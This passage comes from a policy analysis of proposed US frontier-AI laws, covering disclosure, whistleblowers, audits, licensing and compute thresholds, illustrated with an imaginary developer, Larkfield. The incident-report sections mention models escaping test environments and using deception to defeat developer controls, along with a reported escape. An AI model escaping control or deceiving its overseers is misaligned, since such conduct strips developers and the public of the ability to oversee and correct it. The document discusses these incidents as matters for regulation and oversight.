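The offer would appeal most to companies that sell AI to hospitals, law firms and accountants. It would give a company that makes companion chatbots for teenagers no reason to publish anything, because teenagers use the chatbots directly rather than through a professional. It would also do little about the pathogen, because the victims of an epidemic would not be clients of a professional who had used Larkfield's model, so the act would not protect Larkfield from their lawsuits.

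A developer that accepted the bargain would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new type of failure. It could withhold trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. The FRONTIER Act, whose requirements would be mandatory, would let developers redact trade secrets from the public version even if they concerned safety.

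### Disclosure by employees

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) would bar employers from punishing workers who report certain AI problems to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers. The other disclosure bills let the company write the report, so it could hide a result by wording it vaguely or leaving it out, while an employee could send the original result.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect workers who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The protection for reporting dangers matters most for frontier models. When Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, no federal law required Larkfield to test its model or fix what it found, so an engineer who told Congress about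 the pathogen result would have been reporting a grave danger but perhaps no violation.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the discussion draft of June 2026, had a similar protection but defined an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law. It also protected the kinds of disclosure listed in the whistleblower law for federal employees, which include reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That might have covered Larkfield's engineer, although a court would have needed to decide how a list written for civil servants applied to a private company. A worker who won a case could have got the job back with double back pay, and no employment contract could have waived these rights.

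The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel through which any member of the public, including employees, could report an incident to the Commerce Department. But nothing in the bill would stop a developer from firing an engineer who used it. Restoring the draft's section on this protection would fix the problem at almost no cost to the government.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

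Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft, which also covered job training, cybersecurity and research. On July 23, they and two more members from each party introduced a revised version of the part on frontier models as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill, H.R.9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

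The draft applied only to developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue, so a well-funded company with no customers could have trained a frontier model without having to report to anyone. The July bill would apply its basic duties to every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. It would add duties for "large" developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have the most duties.

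Large developers would also have to register with the Commerce Department each year and, if privately held, name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. They could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration. This resembles a license, except that the bill gives officials no power to refuse a registration because a model is dangerous.

### Safety plans that bind their authors

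Both versions would require large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The July bill defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The plan must explain how the company identifies dangerous abilities, protects model weights, uses outside assessors and decides whether to release a model.

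The July bill would require a developer to follow its plan as well as publish it. Suppose the bill is in force and Larkfield, now a large developer, intends to release its model on March 1, 2029. If the model gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen and Larkfield's plan rules out releasing such models, the release would break federal law, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop it.

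Larkfield could easily avoid this, though, by changing the plan on February 28 and taking until March 30 to publish its reasons. The bill would have the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security set minimum requirements for the plans, and these might include a limit on last-minute changes. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's power to write rules as "narrow". A company that expected trouble could also write a vague plan from the start.

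Every frontier developer, large or not, would have to publish a report on each new model by the time it is released. The report must include the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment made under the developer's framework. Smaller developers don't need a framework, so they might have no results to include. The public version may omit trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, but the Under Secretary must receive a complete copy. This is better than the arrangement in H.R.8094, because at least one official could see what the company had removed. The June draft only required the company to keep the complete version for five years.

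### Incident reports

The June draft gave developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. The July bill allows 72 hours after a developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. Both versions would give developers 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The July bill is faster than the draft but narrower in one respect. The draft counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as an incident. Read literally, that would include every time a user talked a model out of a refusal, which could have sent officials more reports than they could handle. The July bill removed this category, so if a user got Larkfield's model to explain how to grow the pathogen but no harm followed, Larkfield would probably have nothing to report.

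The bill's other categories are theft of or tampering with model weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls. The deception category, which is new, excludes tests designed to provoke deception and applies only if the behavior shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The bill does not define "loss of control". A model that broke out of a test environment would seem to qualify, but a developer that regained control within minutes could argue that it never really lost it.

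Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited such an escape from the week of the bill's introduction as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, only officials would receive information about incidents. Reports would go confidentially to the Under Secretary and to state attorneys general who asked for them. Congress and the president would get a yearly summary that combined the incidents and did not name the companies.

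Large developers would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The draft provided a channel for such reports but did not require anyone to use it.

### What the outside auditors would do

Under the June draft, licensed independent verification organizations would have held twice-yearly reviews of every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have checked whether each developer followed its safety plan, which a company with a weak plan could easily do, and whether the plan was good enough.

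The July bill would require a large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check that it had followed its plan. The auditor would need relevant expertise and could have no financial interest in the developer, but would not need a license. Only very large developers would have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether their plans and safeguards were adequate. A company that had spent $9 billion on AI would not have to hire one, even if its model were as dangerous as any competitor's.

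Safeguards are adequate under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifiers would have to weigh, for example, the value of faster drug research against a small chance of an epidemic. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, and Larkfield would choose which one to hire. The rules on conflicts of interest would help, but they can't make the comparison objective.

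Verifiers would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and computer systems. At least every six months, they would have to send a report to Larkfield and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Larkfield could not soften it first. Larkfield would have to publish a redacted copy. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after a serious incident. The bill gives officials no express power to investigate an incident themselves, and these extra assessments would partly make up for that, but only at the largest companies.

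### Can anyone order a correction?

Under the July bill, verifiers could recommend corrective action but not order it. Suppose Larkfield has become a very large developer, and on February 1, 2029, its verifier reports that the model's safeguards against growing pathogens are inadequate. Larkfield must explain by February 15 what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has a week to say whether that is enough. Larkfield plans to release the model on March 1 and must publish the redacted report by March 3. If it replies on time but fixes little, and its own plan permits the release, the bill's verification provisions do not make the release illegal.

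A verifier would normally lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, but the July bill makes an exception if the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. The drafters evidently expected some developers to ignore advice, and the exception gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. Another clause directs the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it appears among the rules for licensing verifiers and does not specify who would have to act.

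The bill provides a way to stop a model in an emergency. A verifier that decides inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The June draft allowed seven days and sent the matter to the attorney general. Under the July bill, the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, then for renewable 90-day periods on a full finding. The order would have to describe any correction that could remove the danger. Larkfield could therefore have to fix its safeguards before March 1, but only if the Secretary judged the danger imminent and chose to act.

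The emergency procedure would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration's informal restrictions of 2026 would then need a written basis, and the developer could demand a hearing.

### How the state laws compare

California and New York had already enacted many of the same duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December. The comparison below is based on the federal texts and, for the state laws, the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis.

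| | June draft | July bill | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ownership filing | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The draft's deadline matched California's, but the July bill adopted New York's and added an ownership filing like the one in New York. Its whistleblower provisions moved closer to California's SB 53, which forbids retaliation and requires large developers to tell employees about their rights and give them an anonymous way to report problems inside the company.

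Outside audits are the main federal addition to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although Illinois lawmakers passed a bill, SB 315, that also requires them. Trahan's office named all three as the kind of state law that the July bill was meant to displace. A Californian engineer at Larkfield might still be able to rely on SB 53's whistleblower rules, because the bill would not clearly override them.

The June draft could have reduced disclosure about training data. Trahan's office told the Washington Examiner for *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft would have overridden a California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data. The draft did not require such summaries itself. The July bill would override only state disclosure rules connected to catastrophic risk, so the California law would probably survive.

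### Is disclosure enough?

Disclosure is a small burden on a developer compared with a delayed release. A company that already complies with SB 53 has written most of the plan that the FRONTIER Act would require. Government mistakes also do less damage in disclosure rules than in release tests, because a pointless question wastes only some staff time, while a faulty test could keep a useful model off the market for months.

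Supporters can also argue that Congress needs evidence before it writes stricter rules. Nobody outside the companies knows how often frontier models escape their developers' control, and a few years of mandatory reports would help answer that question. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called the bill "only the first step".

The July bill does less with this evidence than the draft did. The draft required CAISI's director to identify gaps in the center's legal powers and recommend changes to Congress each year from 2028. The July bill requires only the yearly summary of incidents. But the July bill has no expiry date, while the draft's reporting duties would have expired three years after enactment. Developers would have had a year under the draft to publish their first plans, so Congress would have had about two years of experience with them before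 the duties expired.

Critics doubt that reports would prevent a disaster. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the June draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". Disclosure works by giving others a chance to respond, and the timing in these bills often leaves them none. Larkfield could publish its report on the pathogen with the model. Customers might stay away and officials might start drafting an emergency order, but someone who wanted to grow the pathogen could start the same day.

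If Larkfield sells access through its own servers, officials who read the report on March 1 could have the model suspended within days, but a suspension would come too late if Larkfield had already published the weights. The sponsors could address much of this problem without licensing by requiring developers to send the full report to the Commerce Department 30 days before publishing any weights.

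## Did any bill require a license?

No bill introduced in Congress in 2024 or 2025 would have required a full license for a frontier model. Two earlier frameworks proposed licensing by name. The one from Senator Mitt Romney's group described a full license, but the group dropped the idea when it wrote a bill. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a full license, did not appear until December 2026. By then the Trump administration had influenced when some companies released their models, and to whom, without any licensing law.

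A full license meets two conditions. The developer must get official permission before it acts, so a model stays off the market if officials do nothing. Officials must also be able to refuse permission because the model is too dangerous, not just because a form is incomplete. Many things called licenses don't meet the second condition, such as dog licenses, which a town clerk can't deny to a dog for biting people.

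| Proposal | Does the developer need permission before release? | Can officials refuse because the model is dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, Sept. 2023 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Romney group's framework, Apr. 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill, 2024 | Yes, for the riskiest systems | Yes |
| S.5616, Dec. 2024 | No | Yes, by prohibiting the release |
| S.2938, Sept. 2025 | No, but it must take part in testing | No |
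| Senate negotiators' draft, Sept. 2026 | Not reported | Yes |
| MONITOR Act, Dec. 2026 | Yes | Yes |

### The frameworks of 2023 and 2024

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, then the chair and senior Republican of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, published a short framework in September 2023. Its first proposal was a "licensing regime" under an independent oversight body. According to the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, companies would have to register with this body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, they would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants.

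The framework did not specify when a company needed its license. The senators may have meant before release, but a company could also have applied after its model was already on sale. The conditions concerned the company's programs more than the model itself. For example, Larkfield, the imaginary developer whose model can help a novice grow a pathogen, could have met the testing condition by running good tests, even though the results were alarming.

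The Center for AI Policy, which supported the framework, wanted the licensing body to judge the model too. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* proposed that developers supply analyses of their model's ability to write malware, design bioweapons, copy itself and strategically deceive people. The body would also consider which parts of the model the developer intended to share, and with whom. Under this proposal, Larkfield would have had to submit its pathogen result with its application.

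In April 2024, the center wrote a similar approach into a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have created a federal agency to sort AI systems by level of concern and issue permits for the riskiest. It meets both parts of the test, but no member of Congress introduced it.

Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published their framework the same month. They attached it to a letter to Chuck Schumer and three other senators who were planning AI legislation (Senator Reed's office, 2024). A frontier developer would have to undergo an evaluation and "obtain a license from the oversight entity prior to release". The evaluation would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. The framework would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose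 or intended for work in one of those four fields. Developers would also have to notify the government before starting a training run.

The licenses would come in tiers. Officials could license a low-risk model for open-source release, and a riskier one only for vetted customers or limited public use. They might therefore have let Larkfield supply its model to approved laboratories but not publish the weights. Without tiers, they would have had to either keep the model from vaccine researchers or let everyone have it.

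The senators listed four bodies that might issue the licenses but did not choose one: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a body modeled on the foreign-investment committee CFIUS. They also set no deadline for licensing decisions and did not mention appeals. Those details would have determined how burdensome the license was, but a framework can omit them because it is not legally binding.

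The group may have expected licensing to meet opposition. The press release from Senator Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, did not mention licensing, though it included a request for public comments by May 17. In December, the group, joined by Senator Maggie Hassan, introduced S.5616, which replaced the license with a deployment veto. Senator Hassan's office still described the bill as "crafted based on" the framework.

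### Why neither frontier bill was a license

S.5616 fails the first part of the test because Larkfield could have released its model after reporting its test results, without an answer from officials. The bill passes the second part because officials could have prohibited the release over weak safeguards. It had no approval step, although the sponsors' promise of a "presumption of approval" made it sound as if it did.

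S.2938 would ban developers from releasing an AI system without taking part in federal testing, which may be why some reports called it an approval system, but officials could not refuse a developer that cooperated. A bill that combined this ban with S.5616's power to refuse would have been close to a full license.

On licensing, S.2938 requires only recommendations from the Energy Secretary, although Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a license two years earlier.

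### How voluntary reviews came to resemble a license

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 made the 30-day government review voluntary. Under the order, a developer could also ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and help officials choose which trusted partners received early access.

The order's licensing clause is weaker than the ban Defense One reported. In the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory license. An agency therefore could not cite that section as authority to create one, but another clause left agencies' existing legal powers intact.

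Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic. It applied export controls, which are limits on sending technology abroad or to foreigners, to the company's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos had strong hacking abilities. The controls ended public access to both models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

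On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after sharing their names with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the request involved approving access customer by customer. The administration agreed to a broad launch by July 8.

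Later that month, CNBC's sources said that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' repost of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The denial may have been legally correct, since OpenAI had agreed to a request. But OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the export controls implicitly threatened every developer.

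The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made much the same case on the day of OpenAI's limited release. Its author had argued when Trump signed the order that it established a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and took the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. That went a little far, because two cases in one month, both involving security fears, did not show that every frontier model needed approval.

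For OpenAI, though, the practice nearly passed the test. The company waited for agreement from officials, who could refuse if they thought the model was dangerous. But the practice, which Axios called a "shadow AI policy", lacked most of what a licensing statute normally provides, including a public standard, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal.

Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require licenses without existing statutory authority or a new law, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. Commerce could at least cite its export-control powers in Anthropic's case. OpenAI received only a request, so it had no formal decision to challenge.

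The administration's unpublished August 2026 framework for these reviews would reportedly exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). In October, Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, was still asking which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

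The evidence that companies still needed approval at the end of 2026 is weaker. Hashim and colleagues wrote on December 4 that a legal approval requirement would in effect formalize "the Trump administration's current approach", but they mentioned this only in passing and gave no recent example.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

In September 2026 Trump also signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In October the government's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and told developers to report rogue behavior by their models (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

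On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

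These deadlines do not create a licensing requirement. If Larkfield had signed the accord, it could hire an auditor on December 31 and release its model on March 1, before the auditor reported. It could also release the model after a bad report. The accord would matter more if officials began to require a good audit before agreeing to a launch, but the published commitments do not link audit results to launch approval.

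### The MONITOR Act and the Senate draft

Schiff, a California Democrat, went further than the administration's formal policy. Hashim and colleagues described his MONITOR Act as "a full-on licensing regime", in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the Commerce Department's new regulator had not responded by March 1, Larkfield would have to delay its release. The revised FRONTIER Act would be looser and would set no binding federal safety standards.

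Three months earlier, Schiff had emphasized monitoring in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), where he praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies who would evaluate and report risks. He wrote that developers were losing control of AI agents and that Congress had already failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves. The MONITOR Act has only a few weeks to make progress before the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Schiff will probably have to reintroduce it.

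Senate negotiators, including Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, have discussed a power to block models, which by itself would be a veto. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report on their September draft. The draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models that it judged unsafe, though the negotiators had not agreed how much power to give it.

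A company whose model was blocked could challenge the decision in federal court. That would be clearer than S.5616, which did not mention the courts. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. No text was public in mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether a developer would have to wait for the government's answer.

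### The case for a license

The main argument for licensing is that some releases can't be undone. If Larkfield publishes its weights on March 1 and officials discover the pathogen problem on March 10, no order will retrieve the copies. This can happen under a veto if officials are slow or short of staff, but under a license only if they approve the model by mistake or the company breaks the law. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) argued that governments should be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future models.

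Opponents can reply that this argument applies mainly to published weights. When a company sells access through its own servers, the government can have the model withdrawn, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. Congress could require permission only for publishing weights, or combine a veto with a compulsory waiting period, and prevent most irreversible releases with less burden. That is a good reply, but a user who got instructions for growing a pathogen from Larkfield's servers on March 2 would still have them after a suspension on March 10.

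Supporters also point to aircraft and medicines, which need official approval before they go on sale. Aircraft makers and drug companies still develop new products, and their customers have more reason to trust them because somebody else has checked the evidence.

The Food and Drug Administration approves a medicine for particular conditions, after trials that measure whether patients with those conditions get better. But a frontier model has no single use, and scientists do not agree on which tests would show that it was safe. A licensing agency may also be too cautious, because people will blame it for a disaster caused by a model it approved but will rarely notice the benefits lost when it holds a model back.

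The Romney group's framework partly met these objections. It limited the question to four risks, and its tiers would have allowed restricted access, much as some medicines are available only on prescription. An agency that doubted Larkfield's safeguards could have approved the model for a few laboratories without declaring it safe for everyone.

### The case against a license

One objection to licensing is that it would protect the companies that already lead the field. A large company can hire lawyers and testers to prepare its application and rely on income from its other products while it waits. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and this gave critics reason to suspect that licensing would favor established developers. In 2026, the big companies had seen the administration's secret review rules, while open-source developers were largely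 left out, as Stan argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

The best reply is that a high threshold would exempt nearly all small companies, because anyone who can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can pay for a license application. Public rules would also remove the advantage that comes from secrecy. This reply will weaken as computing gets cheaper and smaller companies cross the threshold. The Romney group proposed reviewing the threshold regularly, which would help only if officials raised it.

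Delay is a harder problem. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the administration's limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors develop and sell rival models. A licensing law could set a deadline for decisions, but it would also have to specify what happens when officials miss it. If the model counts as approved, the license requirement becomes much like a power to veto releases. If it counts as refused, understaffing alone could keep a harmless model off the market.

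The Institute for Security and Technology found the first of these weaknesses in a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. Under that proposal, the center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests ran past the deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind developers only as far as the center's capacity allowed. A limited release during the review may be the best compromise. GPT-5.6 had a similar release, with some customers able to use it while others waited.

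A license also requires officials to decide how much danger is acceptable, and most of the risks have no agreed measure. Officials could start with the risks they can measure. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argued that the June order rejected an "FDA for AI" but created part of what a compulsory system would need, because it called for a government test of when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. However, that test covers only hacking, so it would not help an official decide about Larkfield's pathogen result.

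Uncertainty about the tests doesn't justify assuming that a model is safe, though. Supporters can argue that Larkfield should bear the burden of that uncertainty because it knows the most about the model and profits from its release. This argument is more persuasive when there is some evidence that the model is dangerous than when the model merely used a lot of computing.

A strict license for open-weight models might leave Americans using foreign models in place of American ones, since they could still download a model that a Chinese company had published. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, concluded that restricting the release of open models would be an administrative prior restraint, meaning a government limit on expression before publication. American courts are deeply suspicious of such limits. But Mark and Scher also thought the First Amendment's protection of free speech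 probably did not cover model weights, so a license might survive a challenge.

Tiers would reduce the practical problem, since officials could license low-risk models for open release. The exemption in the administration's August 2026 framework is simpler, but a model's cost is a poor guide to its danger. A small model trained on virus data might be cheap and still need a review. Foreign models are a good reason not to block an American model over abilities that anyone can already download. That reason is weaker if Larkfield's model can do something that no published model can.

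Some opponents worry most about what an administration would do with the power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that a government able to block a developer's revenue could extract concessions, which might start with safety and end with restrictions on speech. The Center for American Progress gave the example of an administration secretly letting the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats.

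A statute could reduce this danger by listing the permitted grounds for refusing a license and requiring written reasons. Some danger would remain because officials would still have to judge whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. But Anthropic and OpenAI faced pressure in 2026 even without a licensing law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule a restriction.

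## Who would have been covered, and what would a breach have cost?

S.5616 and S.2938, the two bills aimed at frontier models, would have covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. When Senator Romney introduced S.5616 in December 2024, no publicly known model had clearly reached that level. By the end of 2026 there were probably about 30. A company that broke the rules for a month would have faced a fine of up to $30 million under S.5616 and at least $30 million under S.2938. The largest developers could easily pay $30 million, but S.5616 also provided for prison terms.

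### The coverage rules

To be covered by S.5616, a model had to meet the computing threshold, be accessible to users in the United States, and be either broadly capable or designed for work on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. A very large model that only forecast the weather would have been exempt. S.2938 uses the computing threshold alone, so the same model would have to go through the Energy Department's testing program.

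The condition about American users was badly drafted for a bill about unreleased models. Read literally, it excluded a model still in training, unless the developer's own staff counted as users. A court would probably have included models that a company meant to offer to Americans, because otherwise officials would have had nothing to review.

| Proposal | Who or what it covers | Who can change the thresholds |
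|---|---|---|
| S.5616, 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or built for a dangerous field, and accessible in the US | Congress, after Commerce recommends changes |
| S.2938, 2025 | Models above 10^26 operations | Energy Secretary proposes, Congress must approve by law |
| H.R.6881, 2023 | Potentially dangerous models with over 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs | FTC, by regulation |
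| H.R.8094, 2026 | Models with over 10 million monthly users or downloads, or above 10^26 operations, or very good at risky tasks | FTC, by regulation |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and over $50 million in revenue | CAISI's director recommends changes yearly from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Commerce official, by regulation, but only upward |

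S.3312 is missing from the table because it had no computing or revenue threshold for AI developers and covered systems by their use.

### Who could move the line

Under S.2938, the Energy Secretary could write a rule with a new definition, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law. A joint resolution goes through both chambers and the president, as a bill does, and S.2938 provides no fast track, so approval could take years. None of the AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Secretary could therefore do little more than recommend a new definition. But the definition determines which companies must hand over their model weights on request, and it is reasonable to want elected members of Congress to decide that.

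S.5616 gave officials even less power. It required the Commerce Secretary to send Congress any recommended changes to the definition at least every two years, based on models' ability to increase CBRN and cyber risks. Those changes would have taken effect only if Congress amended the law.

Both transparency bills let the FTC raise or lower thresholds by regulation, after public comment. This power covered the numbers of users and outputs in H.R.6881, and it covers users, downloads and computing power in H.R.8094. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule was published.

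### The data center calculation

S.5616 would also have required owners to report data centers with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, the same capacity as in Biden's order. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of the maximum, the same site would need about 29 days.

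A site half that size would not have had to report, although it could have trained a covered model in about 58 days at 40 percent use. A developer could also have split a training run between two sites, because the definition counted only machines in the same place.

The bill did not specify what kind of operation to count. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip when Romney introduced the bill, can perform about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. An owner would have reached the threshold with about 100,000 chips if 16-bit operations counted, or about 50,000 if 8-bit operations did. The Commerce Department could have specified which to count in its reporting procedures.

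### How many models are above 10^26?

The first model known to have crossed the threshold was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. The smallest data center that S.5616 would have covered would have needed about 133 days to train it, running at 40 percent of capacity. Epoch's list from mid-2025 puts one other model above the threshold, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch calls that estimate speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may have been below the threshold.

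Many more models have probably crossed the threshold since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. Its main projection reaches 235 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, which is broadly consistent. Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the models at the center of the 2026 access disputes, have very probably crossed the threshold.

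Going from 30 models to 235 in three years would mean about 68 new models a year, or more than one a week, and the Energy Department would have to test all of them under S.2938. Epoch counts only new training runs, so three differently tuned versions of one model add one to its total, but the bills could treat some of those versions as separate models.

Outsiders can't say exactly which models a bill would cover, because developers often keep their training compute secret. Epoch can estimate it from a model's scores on standard tests, but its estimates for models with known figures were off by an average factor of 2.2. It puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, but an error of that size could put the true figure at 1.4 × 10^26, which is above it. Officials would therefore have to rely largely on what developers told them.

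### Ways around a compute threshold

Training methods improve, so a fixed threshold exempts more capable models over time. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, needed 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train its model with the pathogen problem, and better methods halve the computing needed each year. A year later, a rival could build an equally dangerous model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and neither S.5616 nor S.2938 would cover it. The FRONTIER Act directs the under secretary to consider such improvements when setting the thresholds. These improvements are a reason to lower the computing threshold, but the under secretary could not lower it.

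Distillation means training a small model on a larger one's output. Larkfield could generate millions of answers with its large model, then use 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold, to train a small model on them. The small model would probably be worse at most tasks but might keep the dangerous ability. Neither S.5616 nor S.2938 mentions distillation or settles whether the computing used for the large model counts toward the small one's total.

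The FRONTIER Act deals with distillation only in an emergency. If the Commerce Secretary suspended Larkfield's model, the order would normally extend to any later model trained in substantial part on its output. But it would bind only Larkfield, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted with them. An unconnected company that had already collected the model's answers through an ordinary customer account could train its own copy.

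Developers also do a growing share of their work after the first training run, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. S.5616 referred to the "total quantity" of computing used in training, which probably included this later work. The FRONTIER Act and H.R.8094 expressly include it, but H.R.8094 counts only computing that the company itself used, so a startup that adapted another company's large model would not reach the threshold just because the original developer had.

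None of the bills counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and often do better when they work longer. Larkfield could improve its model's results this way without increasing its training compute. S.2938 comes close to covering this because its definition of "computing power" includes the resources for running a model, but its threshold applies only to the amount used in training.

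### Open-weight and foreign models

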